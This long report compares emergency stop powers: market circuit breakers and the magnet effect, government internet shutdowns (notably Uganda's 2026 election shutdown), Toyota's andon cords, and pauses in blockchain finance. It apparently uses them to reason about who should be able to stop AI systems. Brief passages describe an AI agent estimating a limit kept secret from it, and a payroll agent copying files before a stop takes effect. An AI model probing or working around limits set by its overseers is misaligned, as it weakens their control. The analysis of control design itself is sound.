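If an index is down 6% and trading may stop at 7%, an investor who needs cash today is safest selling now. If many investors reason this way, their selling pushes the loss to 7%. This is the magnet effect, which *An empirical behavioural order-driven model with price limit rules* (2017) traces to Subrahmanyam (1994). The expectation of a halt may therefore start something like a bank run. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) points out that investors' failure to coordinate can also drive share prices down in a spiral, and that circuit breakers are the standard tool for containing one.

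*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) gives the most developed argument for the effect. It compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. In the model, a halt prevents investors from adjusting their holdings when news arrives, so they want to hold fewer shares as a halt approaches. The price has to drop to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer. The paper also examines trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market neared the next threshold, prices swung more, sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises, and trading increased. The swings grew fastest closest to the threshold.

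These patterns fit the model, but they would also appear to some extent without a breaker, because prices tend to swing widely on days when the market has already fallen by nearly 7%. There are also few cases to study. Between the introduction of the price bands and the exchanges' 2021 report, the index fell by 6% or more on only five days, all of them in March 2020.

The exchanges read those days as evidence against a magnet effect. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then turned back, and on the other four days it fell past 7% to various levels with no obvious link to a threshold. This is weak evidence too. Price movements after a halt reveal little about whether people hurried to sell before it, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after steep overnight falls. Prices slid gradually towards the threshold during the trading day only on 18 March. WFE, the exchanges'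 international trade body, looked directly at the period before the halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading. However, the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to accelerate towards the threshold.

China's breaker is a better test, because reaching the 7% threshold ended trading for the day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) found that when a halt was imminent, index futures prices were no more likely to fall and their overall volatility stayed stable, but sudden price jumps became more likely.

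There is far more data on daily price limits, which several Asian exchanges impose on individual shares. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews this research. In five-minute returns for 345 Taiwanese shares, prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one. A study of 439 Taiwanese shares found acceleration towards both limits, while a study of US Treasury bond futures found that prices tended to turn back from the limits. Results for China also conflict, and some studies found acceleration only towards the upper limit.

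Panic selling can't explain a rush towards an upper limit. VoxChina's *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* offers another explanation, based on records of investors' accounts at the Shenzhen exchange. Some speculators plan around the published limit, deliberately pushing a share up to it and selling the next day. Presumably they sell in the morning to people who couldn't buy the day before because of the limit.

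The magnet effect therefore seems most plausible where thresholds are tight or halts are long, and there is little evidence for it at the US threshold of 7%. Traders have much less reason to worry about losing 15 minutes of trading than about losing a day. Even the exchanges drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which has never been reached.

### Planning around a published rule

Honest traders benefit from a published threshold too. In March 2020 the NYSE opened a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before each halt began, because everyone could see the index approaching 7%. A secret or random threshold would be harder to exploit, but it would prevent this preparation and leave investors guessing when they might lose access to their money. An AI agent's owner has more freedom, since the owner could tell staff the limit without telling the agent. But an agent that stays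 within the limit one day and is cut off the next may be able to estimate it.

Choosing a measure that is hard to distort gives some protection. The exchanges rejected tying halts to the price of a single fund or futures contract because one burst of orders can move it. In December 2020, a leading S&P 500 fund jumped from about $365 to $378 and fell back in less than a second. The index itself is much harder to distort because it combines the prices of 500 shares. Its weakness was that one company calculated it without a fully independent backup, a shared dependence similar to that of Salem's two breakers, which used the same faulty type of latch. The company agreed to arrange such a backup.

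People still make some decisions during a halt. In March 2020 CME stopped its futures manually after hearing the announcement on the conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. But nobody on the call had to decide whether a 7% fall justified stopping the market, because the exchanges make that judgement when they set the thresholds beforehand and review them afterwards. After March 2020 they kept the thresholds, but CME widened its overnight limit on futures from 5% to 7% and began reopening futures five minutes before shares, to help traders find a price.

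Chen would like regulators to look beyond prices for direct evidence that a market has stopped working. This could have prevented the halt of 16 March, when prices were falling for an obvious reason. But unless someone can define "stopped working" numerically, an official would have to decide within minutes, while firms that stood to gain or lose billions tried to influence the decision.

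## Internet shutdowns ordered by governments

A government can usually cut off the internet whenever an official decides to, whereas US exchanges halt trading only after a stock index falls by 7%. Officials often order shutdowns during protests or elections that threaten the government, which makes them a good test of how easily a centralised shutdown power is captured. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, defines internet shutdowns as intentional disruptions of electronic communications for a particular population or place, according to Global Voices' *Reporting when the internet goes dark* (2026). The definition covers everything from blocking one app to disconnecting a whole country.

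### How an order reaches the network

Most people connect to the internet through a few companies that need a licence from the state. A regulator, minister or security agency sends these companies an order, and their engineers carry it out. The engineers can block particular services, such as WhatsApp, and leave the rest working. They can also throttle connections to 2G speeds or less, which makes most websites unusable.

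A third method is to withdraw routes. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and once an operator withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet has no path to its customers. The operator can also leave the announcements in place and discard the traffic when it arrives.

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that Iran has switched from withdrawing routes to discarding traffic. During protests in 2019, the share of Iranian address blocks announced to the world fell from 85% to as little as 55%. In the shutdowns of 2022 and 2026, it stayed between 80% and 88%, so anyone checking only the announcements would have missed these shutdowns.

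Iran's government can shut down the internet with little help from network operators, because a state company runs the main international gateway. A shutdown that began on 8 January 2026, during the country's largest protests since 1979, lasted until 25 January. The number of machines visible from abroad fell by 94% to 99% on state, commercial and mobile networks alike, which is consistent with a single cut at the gateway. Another shutdown began on 1 March, just after the first US and Israeli strikes, and lasted 86 days. A separate domestic network keeps government and other critical services running, so the state can tolerate a long shutdown more easily than its citizens can.

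### The yearly count

*Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. The 2025 total is the highest since Access Now and its partners began counting in 2016. Myanmar had 95 of the 2025 shutdowns and India had 65, together about half.

| Setting | Shutdowns in 2025 | Countries | Examples of reasons given |
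|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 | Drone attacks, national security |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 | National security, public safety |
| Elections | 12 | 8 | Misinformation, fraud, incitement |
| School examinations | 11 | 6 | Cheating |

Six shutdowns are counted under both protests and elections, and roughly a third of the total falls outside these four groups. Authorities acknowledged only about a third of the protest shutdowns, and for those they cited security or public safety. Most of the protests, however, were against the government or led by the opposition.

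Access Now's staff verify each event by hand, using technical measurements, local media and contacts in the region. They count shutdown decisions rather than hours of disruption. Iraq's exam shutdowns count as six, one for each exam period, although they produced 36 nationwide disruptions. TikTok's 14-hour suspension in the United States in January 2025, under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld, counts as one. Some cases aren't government orders. In Myanmar, eight groups other than the ruling junta imposed 19 of the 95 shutdowns.

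The count also misses events, especially in war zones, where few people can report them. Outside measurements reveal some of the missed events. OONI, a project that collects connection tests from volunteers, received no data from Uganda between 14 and 16 January 2026. Its *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) explains that missing data can itself indicate a shutdown.

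The upward trend is less clear than the totals suggest. The coalition behind the count has grown from about 70 organisations to more than 366, so it probably detects more shutdowns than it used to. Totals for past years also rise as more shutdowns are discovered. TechRadar's *2024 was the worst year on record for internet freedoms* (2025) gave the original figure for 2024 as 296. Blocks of particular platforms rose by 17 in 2025, while the total rose by nine, so most of the recent growth may be in these narrower measures.

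### Uganda's election shutdown

On 13 January 2026, two days before a general election, the Uganda Communications Commission ordered all licensed operators to suspend public internet access from 6 p.m. A week earlier it had publicly said it wouldn't. The order, which appears in full in New Vision's *Uganda Communications Commission explains internet shutdown* (2026), also stopped sales of new SIM cards and told operators to disable mobile VPNs, which people use to get round blocks. Any operator that couldn't carry out the instruction had to switch off its entire internet infrastructure. An operator that disobeyed could be fined and have its licence suspended.

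Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026) records that traffic in Uganda dropped at 6 p.m. Few people could switch to satellite internet, because Starlink had disabled its Ugandan service on 1 January at the regulator's request. The two largest operators, MTN and Airtel, reportedly lost between 22.8 and 24 billion shillings in data revenue, or about $6.5 million. That is less than 1.5% of what Uganda's telecom companies had earned in the previous quarter, so obeying the order cost the operators far less than losing a licence would have.

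The regulator tried to limit the shutdown's scope by exempting systems such as those of national referral hospitals, core banking, air traffic control, tax payments and the electoral commission's tallying of results. Engineers found it hard to separate these from everything else. *Assessing the Impact of the 2026 Internet Shutdown on Uganda's Digital Economy* (2026), by the African internet-policy organisation CIPESA, reports that tax payments went offline anyway. Telemedicine, which wasn't exempt, also stopped, leaving patients with chronic illnesses without online consultations and routine prescriptions.

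The order had no end date and allowed service to resume only on the regulator's written notice. The shutdown lasted four days and five hours, and The Independent (2026) reports that access returned only after the Electoral Commission declared President Yoweri Museveni the winner. Social media stayed blocked until 26 January. According to Nymynet's *No More VPNs* (2026), Museveni's son, who heads the army, was the first to announce its return.

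No court reviewed the order before it took effect, and the government hadn't declared a state of emergency (CIPESA, 2026). Two lawyers then petitioned the High Court, arguing that the shutdown had no lawful authority and that no one had published a formal legal instrument to justify it (pleadings quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uganda*). Lawsuits over the shutdowns during the 2016 and 2021 elections had not succeeded by March 2026.

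### Estimates of the economic loss

Estimates of what the shutdown cost Uganda differ by a factor of several hundred:

| Source of the estimate | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NetLoss calculator | Lost national output | $0.57 million |
| COST tool | Lost national output | $16 million |
| Small-business federation | Daily losses during Covid-19, multiplied by four | $24 million a day |
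| Payment firms' association | Payments that could not go through | 1.4 trillion shillings, about $380 million |

COST, the tool behind CIPESA's figure, broadly multiplies the length of a shutdown by the share of the economy that depends on the internet. This counts delayed business as lost, although a customer who can't order a phone on Wednesday may buy one on Monday. NetLoss estimates the effect statistically from past shutdowns. Its estimate, published by the Internet Society Uganda Chapter (2026), is equivalent to about 2 billion shillings, less than a tenth of the data revenue that MTN and Airtel reportedly lost. The gap suggests that the NetLoss estimate is too low, although lost revenue can overstate lost output because customers may have spent the money elsewhere.

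The highest estimate assumes that 40% of the roughly 893 billion shillings in daily digital payments couldn't go through (UG Standard, 2026), but most of that money still existed when the internet came back. The small-business federation admits its figure is a guess, and its director told The Observer that the losses were "yet to be fully quantified".

Global totals have the same weaknesses. The VPN review site Top10VPN, which also put Uganda's loss at $16 million, estimates that shutdowns cost the world $19.7 billion in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies* (2026). None of these figures includes the effects of missed prescriptions or of investors staying away. They show that even a short shutdown is expensive, but are too rough to weigh against a claimed gain in safety.

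### Do shutdowns prevent violence?

Governments have a serious argument for this power. A false rumour can gather a mob faster than the police can respond, and unlike a killing, a shutdown can be reversed. Russia's authorities cite drone threats, and in Myanmar some of the forces fighting the junta also restrict the internet for security reasons. The Uganda Communications Commission (2026) called its shutdown "a necessary and proportionate step" against misinformation, fraud and incitement, and described the election as largely peaceful. That doesn't show that the shutdown helped, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

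Research gives little support to the claim that shutdowns calm unrest. In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak compared daily records of protests and shutdowns across Indian states in 2016. Violent protest increased during shutdowns, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Rydzak suggests that peaceful demonstrations depend more on coordination than riots do, so people who lose the means to organise them may riot instead. But officials also tend to cut the internet when they expect violence, so daily records can't fully separate the effect of a shutdown from violence that would have happened anyway.

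Anita Gohdes (2015), in *Pulling the Plug*, found that government forces in Syria's civil war killed significantly more people during network outages. She also used overlaps between several lists of victims to estimate how many deaths had gone unrecorded, and found no systematic link between outages and under-reporting. The outages therefore looked more like part of military offensives than a way of hiding them. This is some evidence against the common charge that governments cut the internet mainly to conceal abuses, but it comes from only one war.

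Shutdowns can also increase the rumours they are supposed to stop. UNESCO has warned that they cut off journalists and public authorities along with everyone else, according to allAfrica (2026). Uganda's shutdown may have increased mistrust, as the Institute for Security Studies argues in *Did Uganda's internet shutdowns during elections backfire?*, but this is commentary rather than a measured result.

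### What courts have required

In January 2020, India's Supreme Court set out the best-known limits on shutdown orders in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, a case about the shutdown that began in Kashmir the previous August. It held that the government must publish its orders so that people can challenge them, that each restriction must be necessary and proportionate, and that an indefinite suspension is unlawful. It also told the official review committee to re-examine orders every seven working days. The court didn't restore the connection, and Kashmir got 4G mobile service back only in February 2021.

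In November 2020 the Indian government capped each shutdown order at 15 days, but officials can issue another when one expires. In 2023 the state of Manipur kept mobile internet off for most of seven months through a series of short orders. India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, its fewest since 2017. The ruling may have contributed to this, although the decline came years later and has other possible causes.

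The court of the West African bloc ECOWAS has ruled against several governments. In 2020 it found that Togo had violated freedom of expression by cutting the internet during protests in 2017, because no national law authorised the shutdown. It awarded compensation. It also ruled against Nigeria's seven-month suspension of Twitter. CIPESA's *Mozambique's Internet Shutdown Case* (2026) explains that the court went further in a 2023 judgment on Guinea, holding that a restriction must have a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate, as well as having a legal basis.

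Togo's practice didn't change for long. During protests in 2025, the authorities blocked several platforms and throttled the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for more than two months. The judgments on Togo and Guinea each came about three years after the events, too late to shorten a shutdown, and paying compensation matters little to a government compared with losing power.

Other courts have ruled on who may order a shutdown. Zimbabwe's High Court ruled in January 2019 that the state security minister had no authority to do so. In July 2026 Mozambique's Constitutional Council struck down 18 provisions of a telecommunications decree, including powers to suspend services, because only parliament could create powers that restrict fundamental rights. These rulings force a government to act openly through the legislature, but a government with a loyal majority can still pass the law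 it wants. Some proposed AI laws include similar procedural limits.

### When the holder gains from stopping

In Uganda, a government seeking re-election controlled the internet shutdown, which deprived its opponents of a way to organise and to report what they saw at the polls. Officials may sincerely have feared violence, but nobody outside the government had a say in the decision, and the operators who might have refused had strong reasons to obey. Uganda's case was not unusual. Worldwide, 70 shutdowns in 2025 coincided with grave abuses such as killings or torture.

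The same incentives apply to restoring access. The government of Equatorial Guinea cut off the internet on the island of Annobón after protests in July 2024, and it was still off in March 2026. *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts 75 shutdowns that continued from 2025 into 2026 and reports that shutdowns with no end date are becoming more common each year. A court order or an automatic expiry date helps only if the government can't ignore the order or renew the shutdown.

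The coalition's count of 313 shutdowns doesn't give a rate of misuse that can be applied to AI. The coalition opposes every shutdown, so its count doesn't separate justified shutdowns from unjustified ones. The count also leaves out dangers during which a government could have cut the internet but chose not to.

The motives differ as well. Cutting the internet silences a government's critics directly, whereas switching off one AI model usually leaves them with other ways to speak. This difference would shrink if people came to rely on a few models for news and organising. A government might also use a stop order to punish an AI company or favour its rival, which is one possible motive for the US order that took the model Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. But a government that depends on a model for its army or tax revenue may be tempted to keep it running even if it is dangerous, and counting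 shutdowns wouldn't reveal that kind of capture.

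## Assembly lines that any worker may stop

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line who notices a fault can call for the line to stop, without asking a manager first. This is distributed control with k = 1, close to the opposite of Uganda's internet shutdown. A plant with thousands of such workers still runs for most of the day, mainly because a call brings help before the line stops. Companies in other industries have formally given their workers a similar right, but the workers often don't use it.

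### From a pull to a stop

The andon is a large signboard of numbered lamps, and the andon cord is a rope that hangs above the line. A worker who finds a problem, such as a bolt that won't tighten, pulls the cord. A lamp with the station's number lights up, and a supervisor hurries over. The line keeps moving to the next "fixed position", the point at which workers finish one complete job, and stops there if the problem hasn't been fixed. Toyota described this procedure in a booklet of April 1992, which Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) reproduces in part.

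The supervisor, usually called a team leader, has about 5 to 30 seconds to help fix the problem before the line stops. Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026) takes this figure from a handbook by Liker and Meier. If the worker and team leader fix the bolt in time, the team leader pulls the cord again and the line keeps moving, which is how most calls end.

Waiting for the fixed position also protects the other stations. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, a halt at any other moment would interrupt everyone else's work and could lead to mistakes such as incorrect assembly. In the layout that Liker and Meier describe, small buffers separate the segments of the line, so one segment can stop while the next carries on. The buffers hold no more than about ten minutes of work in total. Even a brief stop loses more time than it lasts, though, because the workers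 have to get back in step afterwards.

Some machines at Toyota detect faults and stop by themselves. The company traces this principle to an 1896 loom that stopped when a thread broke. The line therefore has automated control for faults that a sensor can recognise and distributed control for the rest.

### Two thousand pulls a week, or two

According to BBC figures in Lean Blog (2007), workers made roughly 2,000 pulls a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and two a week at a truck plant Ford had just built in Dearborn, Michigan. The training firm Gemba Academy puts the Kentucky figure at 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles, which over a five-day week is more than twelve times the BBC's number. The two figures may refer to different years or different parts of the plant, and neither measures how many pulls stopped the line.

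Actual stops seem to be rare. Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012) describes a tour of a Toyota line in Japan where visitors saw workers pull the cords almost constantly but the line stop only once. This was a single tour, but arithmetic also suggests that stops are rare. If each of the Kentucky plant's 5,000 daily pulls stopped the whole plant for just ten seconds, it would lose almost 14 hours a day.

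Ford presumably didn't have a thousand times fewer faults. The BBC blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. But Liker told Lean Blog that Ford had worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years and created team leaders to answer calls. Its finance department then warned the plant that it might lose the team leaders unless they proved their worth against a sister plant that had none. Liker thinks the old culture prevailed. He thinks the approach would have worked given time, though he admits he can't prove it.

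Letting anyone call a stop suits an assembly line because the person fitting a part is usually the first to see that it doesn't fit, and a mistaken call takes up a few seconds of a team leader's time. Workers also have to expect help when they pull the cord. Mark Graban, the consultant who runs Lean Blog, points out that when a worker pulls it, a number lights up and a supervisor walks over at once, whereas a defect that a worker lets pass turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't linked to anyone. The supervisor's reaction to a mistaken call can determine whether that worker ever pulls the cord again.

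Toyota bears a large standing cost for this help, since the Japanese plant had an average of one team leader for every eight workers. Graban has seen a hospital install a "stop the line" system for patient safety that sent calls to an email inbox or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail. Staff there were allowed to raise an alarm but could not be sure that anyone would come.

### When workers don't use the right

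Many companies have a policy called stop-work authority, under which any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe. In 2010 the RAD Group, a safety consultancy, asked more than 2,600 employees in 14 countries what they did when they saw something unsafe. They intervened in 39% of cases, according to EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention*. The RAD Group adds that 20.7% of the interventions failed to stop the danger, which means that employees stopped about 31% of the dangers they saw. The survey focused heavily on oil and gas and relied on employees' own accounts, which probably make their conduct look better than it was. But the firm offers safety training, so it had a commercial interest in finding a problem.

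Workers stay silent for reasons other than lack of permission. The RAD Group found that 97% of workers felt they had the authority to stop work, as NASP's *60% of Safety Risks Go Unreported* reports. Many kept quiet because they doubted they could intervene effectively, according to Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011) in *Study*. Others may be new to the crew or have colleagues who tell them "this is how we've always done it", as SHRM notes.

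If five people saw the same danger and each had an independent 31% chance of stopping it, at least one would succeed 84% of the time. But witnesses affect one another. Safety+Health describes workers who notice a hazard and say nothing because of the bystander effect, which may also have kept the riders at Davis station from pressing the button.

Fear of losing their jobs can keep a whole crew from stopping unsafe work. *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives* reports that many workers felt they could oppose unsafe conditions only by quitting. Canadian law gives everyone the right to refuse unsafe work, yet young workers who knew this were reluctant to use it, according to research cited in *Higher unemployment and higher work-related traumatic fatality*. *Injury Profiles Associated with Artisanal and Small-Scale Gold Mining in Tarkwa, Ghana* reports that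 only 45 of 371 employees at small gold mines had ever refused to work over safety. The hazards that led those 45 to refuse included cracked pit floors and machines that stayed broken after several complaints. Such fear affects all the workers together, like the shared defect in Salem's breakers, so giving more of them the right to stop work hardly helps.

At one water company, by contrast, crews often stopped work. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study in which a researcher rode along with six repair crews. On more than half of the days, a crew stopped at least one job, and operators working alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. The study counted any job that a crew considered leaving or left unfinished, including jobs that needed a bigger team or would outlast the shift, so these figures aren't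 comparable with the 39%. They still show that stopping can be routine. Another crew would take over the job, the dispatchers expected this, and nobody asked for a justification.

Written rules mattered much less. In all crews but one, operators said they could not meet at least one item on that day's safety checklists, but they carried on because the next crew would have faced the same obstacle. The researcher saw only one stop that matched a checklist requirement, on a job inside a rail corridor that needed a rail observer, whom the company could arrange. Crews were less willing to stop when a household had no water, when they would leave an open hole, or when no other crew was free. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) reports on ten focus groups in the liquefied gas industry and likewise concludes that stopping depends on circumstances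 as well as on a worker's willingness. For companies that want more stops, adding a spare crew would probably help more than writing another policy document.

### How false stops grow with the number of holders

Even when workers do speak up, a rule that lets any one of them stop the system catches more real dangers but also causes more unnecessary stops. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, analyses this trade-off by comparing a "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead if any one evaluator approves it, with a "hierarchy", in which every level has to approve. The same comparison applies to a proposal to stop a machine. Suppose that two evaluators each independently approve a stop in 80% of real dangers and 20% of false alarms. If either can order the stop, the machine halts in 96% of real dangers and 36% of false alarms. If both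 must agree, it halts in 64% of real dangers and 4% of false alarms.

The two evaluators have the same odds as the two reactor sensors, and the better rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If one alarm in ten is real, letting either evaluator stop the machine is better only when a missed stop does more than nine times as much harm as a false one. Toyota easily meets a condition like this because it has made false stops do so little harm.

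The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When each member of a well-meaning group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most inclined to act, and that person may simply have made the largest error. The group therefore acts too often, and the problem grows with its size. Suppose that each holder of a stop button has a 0.1% chance of pressing it by mistake on any given day, independently of the others:

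| Holders | Chance of a false stop that day if any one can stop the system | Chance if two must call for a stop on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 96% |

With 1,000 holders, the chance that nobody errs is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one false stop is about 63%. Requiring a second person almost eliminates false stops in a group of ten but prevents few in a group of 5,000, so a large group would need a higher k. A higher k would work badly on an assembly line, where often only one worker can see the fault.

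Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone give weight to what the rest of the group would judge. This is good advice if everyone is answering the same question from similar evidence. If 1,000 employees of an AI company have read the same test results and 999 saw no reason to stop the model, the last one should at least wonder why. But an assembly-line worker who can feel that a bolt is loose has evidence that her colleagues lack. If she deferred to them, she would be ignoring the kind of information she was given a stop cord to act on.

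### A short local pause before a full stop

Toyota's approach reduces the harm that each mistaken call does, without reducing the number of such calls. The example with 1,000 holders has one mistaken call a day on average. If each call shut the whole plant for an hour, the plant would lose an average of an hour a day. Suppose instead that team leaders clear 19 calls in 20 before the line reaches the fixed position, and that the remaining call stops one of ten segments for five minutes. The average loss falls to 1.5 seconds of the whole plant's production a day, not counting the team leaders' time and the effort of getting the segments back in step.

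This also makes the power less tempting to misuse. A worker with a grudge can stop one segment for a few minutes, in view of a supervisor, which gives far less leverage than a switch for the entire factory would.

The delay before the stop is safe only if the danger grows slowly. A loose bolt is no worse after 30 seconds, but the payroll agent from the opening example could copy another fifty files in that time. For such an agent, a company could put the stop before the review. Any employee's call would freeze the agent as soon as it finished its current operation, and a reviewer would then have ten minutes to release it or shut it down permanently. Engineers would have to choose the stopping points in advance, as Toyota does with its fixed positions. An agent moving a hospital's database, for example, could stop after each complete record. The company would also need reviewers on duty overnight,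 or an agent frozen at night would stay frozen until morning.

### Who has a cord and who doesn't

An andon cord lets assembly workers, who rarely have a say in an emergency, make a decision that managers far above them would normally make. But everyone with a cord works for the same company, so giving cords to twice as many workers would still exclude the customers who will drive the cars and the people who live beside the plant.

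Workers can act on customers' behalf to some extent by catching defects before the cars are sold, but they do so on the company's terms. Ford's finance department could threaten the jobs of the people who answered the calls without removing any cords. Workers may also want different things than outsiders do. Refinery workers depend on the plant for their wages, and may tolerate smoke that the neighbours wouldn't. Crews at the water company cared a good deal about customers, but this often made them keep working, because the customers wanted their water back.

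Neighbours with their own cord could rarely tell a dangerous flame from a routine one, so they would probably cause many false stops. They might do better with a representative who can enter the plant, see the instruments and call a short pause.

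## Emergency pauses in blockchain finance by key-holders, councils and votes

People who use blockchain finance deposit money in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and move money by fixed rules, for example to lend it or exchange it for another currency. A thief who finds a mistake in such a program can often empty it within minutes because no bank has to approve the transfers, and the transfers are hard to reverse. Many projects therefore include an emergency pause, which typically blocks trading while someone looks for the fault. Depositors usually don't control the pause themselves. Some projects give that power to a few people with keys, some to a council, and some to a vote of everyone who owns the project's tokens. These projects all face similar attacks, so they offer a rare chance to compare different holders of the same power.

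### Three kinds of holder

Elem and Talmon sort emergency powers by these three kinds of holder and by five levels of scope: a whole network, one currency, one program, one function of a program, and individual accounts.

They collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and set aside 104 that no pause could have helped, such as frauds by a project's own founders. The other 601 cost about $9.6 billion. Somebody intervened in 130 of them, which were only about a fifth of the incidents but accounted for $7.5 billion of the losses. For 52 interventions, the researchers verified the timing and outcome:

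| Holder | Cases | Typical time to contain | Average success | Money protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| Council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| Vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

These times run from the first credible alert, so they exclude any period before anyone noticed the theft. In 2022, thieves took $625 million from the Ronin network, and nobody detected it for six days.

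### Why the slowest holders seem to succeed most

On these figures, votes are by far the slowest way to stop a theft and also the most successful. This mostly reflects the particular five vote cases, which scored 100, 100, 100, 73 and 66%. The 73% case was a 2025 theft on the Sui network, where operators had frozen almost exactly that share of the stolen money before anyone voted. One of the 100% cases was on the Gnosis network, where a vote recovered money that an earlier freeze had secured. Elem and Talmon acknowledge that the vote cases are mostly recoveries or mixtures of this kind, and that their success has more to do with legitimacy than with stopping a theft.

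Key-holders, councils and votes were also used in different kinds of emergency. Two of the five votes changed the rules of an entire network, while key-holders handled most of the routine attacks on single programs. The samples are also so small that changing one of the nine council cases from 100% to zero would lower the council average from 54.4% to 43.3%. A forum summary of the research, *Legitimate Overrides*, reports that success rose from 10.9% in 2024 to 82.5% in 2025 and attributes this to growing professionalism. Such a large jump in one year could also mean that a few incidents dominate the average.

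The difference in speed is more believable, because a ballot must stay open for days and a key-holder only has to sign. Even so, interventions on single accounts or functions took a median of 90 minutes, and those on whole programs or networks took 114, so some key-holders probably took much longer than the 30-minute figure. Narrow interventions did at least as well as broad ones, with average success of 43.5% against 40.4%. The medians were only 25.8% and 10.0%, so a typical intervention saved little and a few very successful ones raised the averages.

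About 80% of the losses came from fewer than 50 incidents. Elem and Talmon conclude that losses follow a power law, a distribution in which a few enormous events make up most of the total, and cite a statistical test with p < 0.001. In the usual form of this test, a small p-value means that the data differ from the proposed curve more than chance would explain, so the result would count against a power law. Even without the test, the losses are clearly concentrated in a few incidents, so a pause is useful mainly against rare, very large thefts.

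### Putting a price on delay

To compare arrangements, Elem and Talmon propose a formula, which adds up the possible kinds of incident:

- Expected cost = standing cost + Σ probability × (containment time × damage rate + disruption)

Suppose a program has a 10% chance each year of a theft that takes $1 million a minute. Key-holders need 30 minutes to pause the program and a council needs 75. The council's extra 45 minutes cost an average of 0.1 × 45 × $1 million, or $4.5 million a year. Assuming both pauses cause the same disruption, the project should prefer key-holders if the extra distrust they cause costs it less than that.

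The formula has no cap on losses, although a thief can't take more than the program holds. Adding one changes the answer:

| Money in the program | Lost if key-holders pause it | Lost if a council pauses it | Yearly advantage of key-holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $25 million | $25 million | None |
| $50 million | $30 million | $50 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $30 million | $75 million | $4.5 million |

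A faster pause saves the smallest program no money because both holders act after the money has gone. Without a cap on losses, the formula would assign a three-day vote a loss of over $4 billion, whatever the program's size.

The formula also omits false stops. It counts disruption only when a real incident occurs, so a nervous key-holder who pauses the program every month adds nothing to the calculated cost. It has no term for malicious stops either. In *Should pause actions on a smart contract only require a single signature?*, a question on a developers' forum, a developer warns that an adversary could time a pause to harm a particular person. For example, a borrower who can't repay during the pause might lose the assets that secured the loan. The developer would rather require two signatures than one.

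The standing cost is the hardest part to estimate. Elem and Talmon multiply a project's market value by a discount for the power to intervene, and by one minus the community's average sentiment. They measured sentiment by running 271 online posts through a program that scores wording from −1 to +1, and the average was +0.028. For a project worth $1 billion with a 1% discount, that average lowers the standing cost from $10 million to $9.72 million. The result depends almost entirely on the discount, which the posts don't measure. Elem and Talmon suggest treating such quantities as aids to thinking, which seems right.

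### Balancer's old and new pools

Balancer is a currency exchange made of programs called pools, which hold depositors' money for others to trade against. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited an error in how its second version rounded numbers. They took more than $100 million on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) gives an outside estimate, made that day, of $128 million. Balancer's later figure, which Elem and Talmon cite, is $94.8 million.

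Whether anyone could stop the theft from a pool depended on when Balancer had released that type of pool. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* promised that the power to pause the second version of Balancer would expire three months after launch, after which nobody, including Balancer, could stop it. Later pools had a six-month window. Balancer relaxed this principle after a theft in 2023. *Payload PR* argued that Balancer could have prevented those losses if it had been able to pause every affected pool, and in 2024 Balancer introduced a sixth version of one pool type with a four-year window.

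The pause windows on existing version 5 pools remained expired, and depositors could leave their money in those pools. They suffered most of the damage in November 2025, ForkLog reports. The pause on version 6 pools protected about $19.3 million, according to AMBCrypto, equal to roughly a fifth of the amount stolen.

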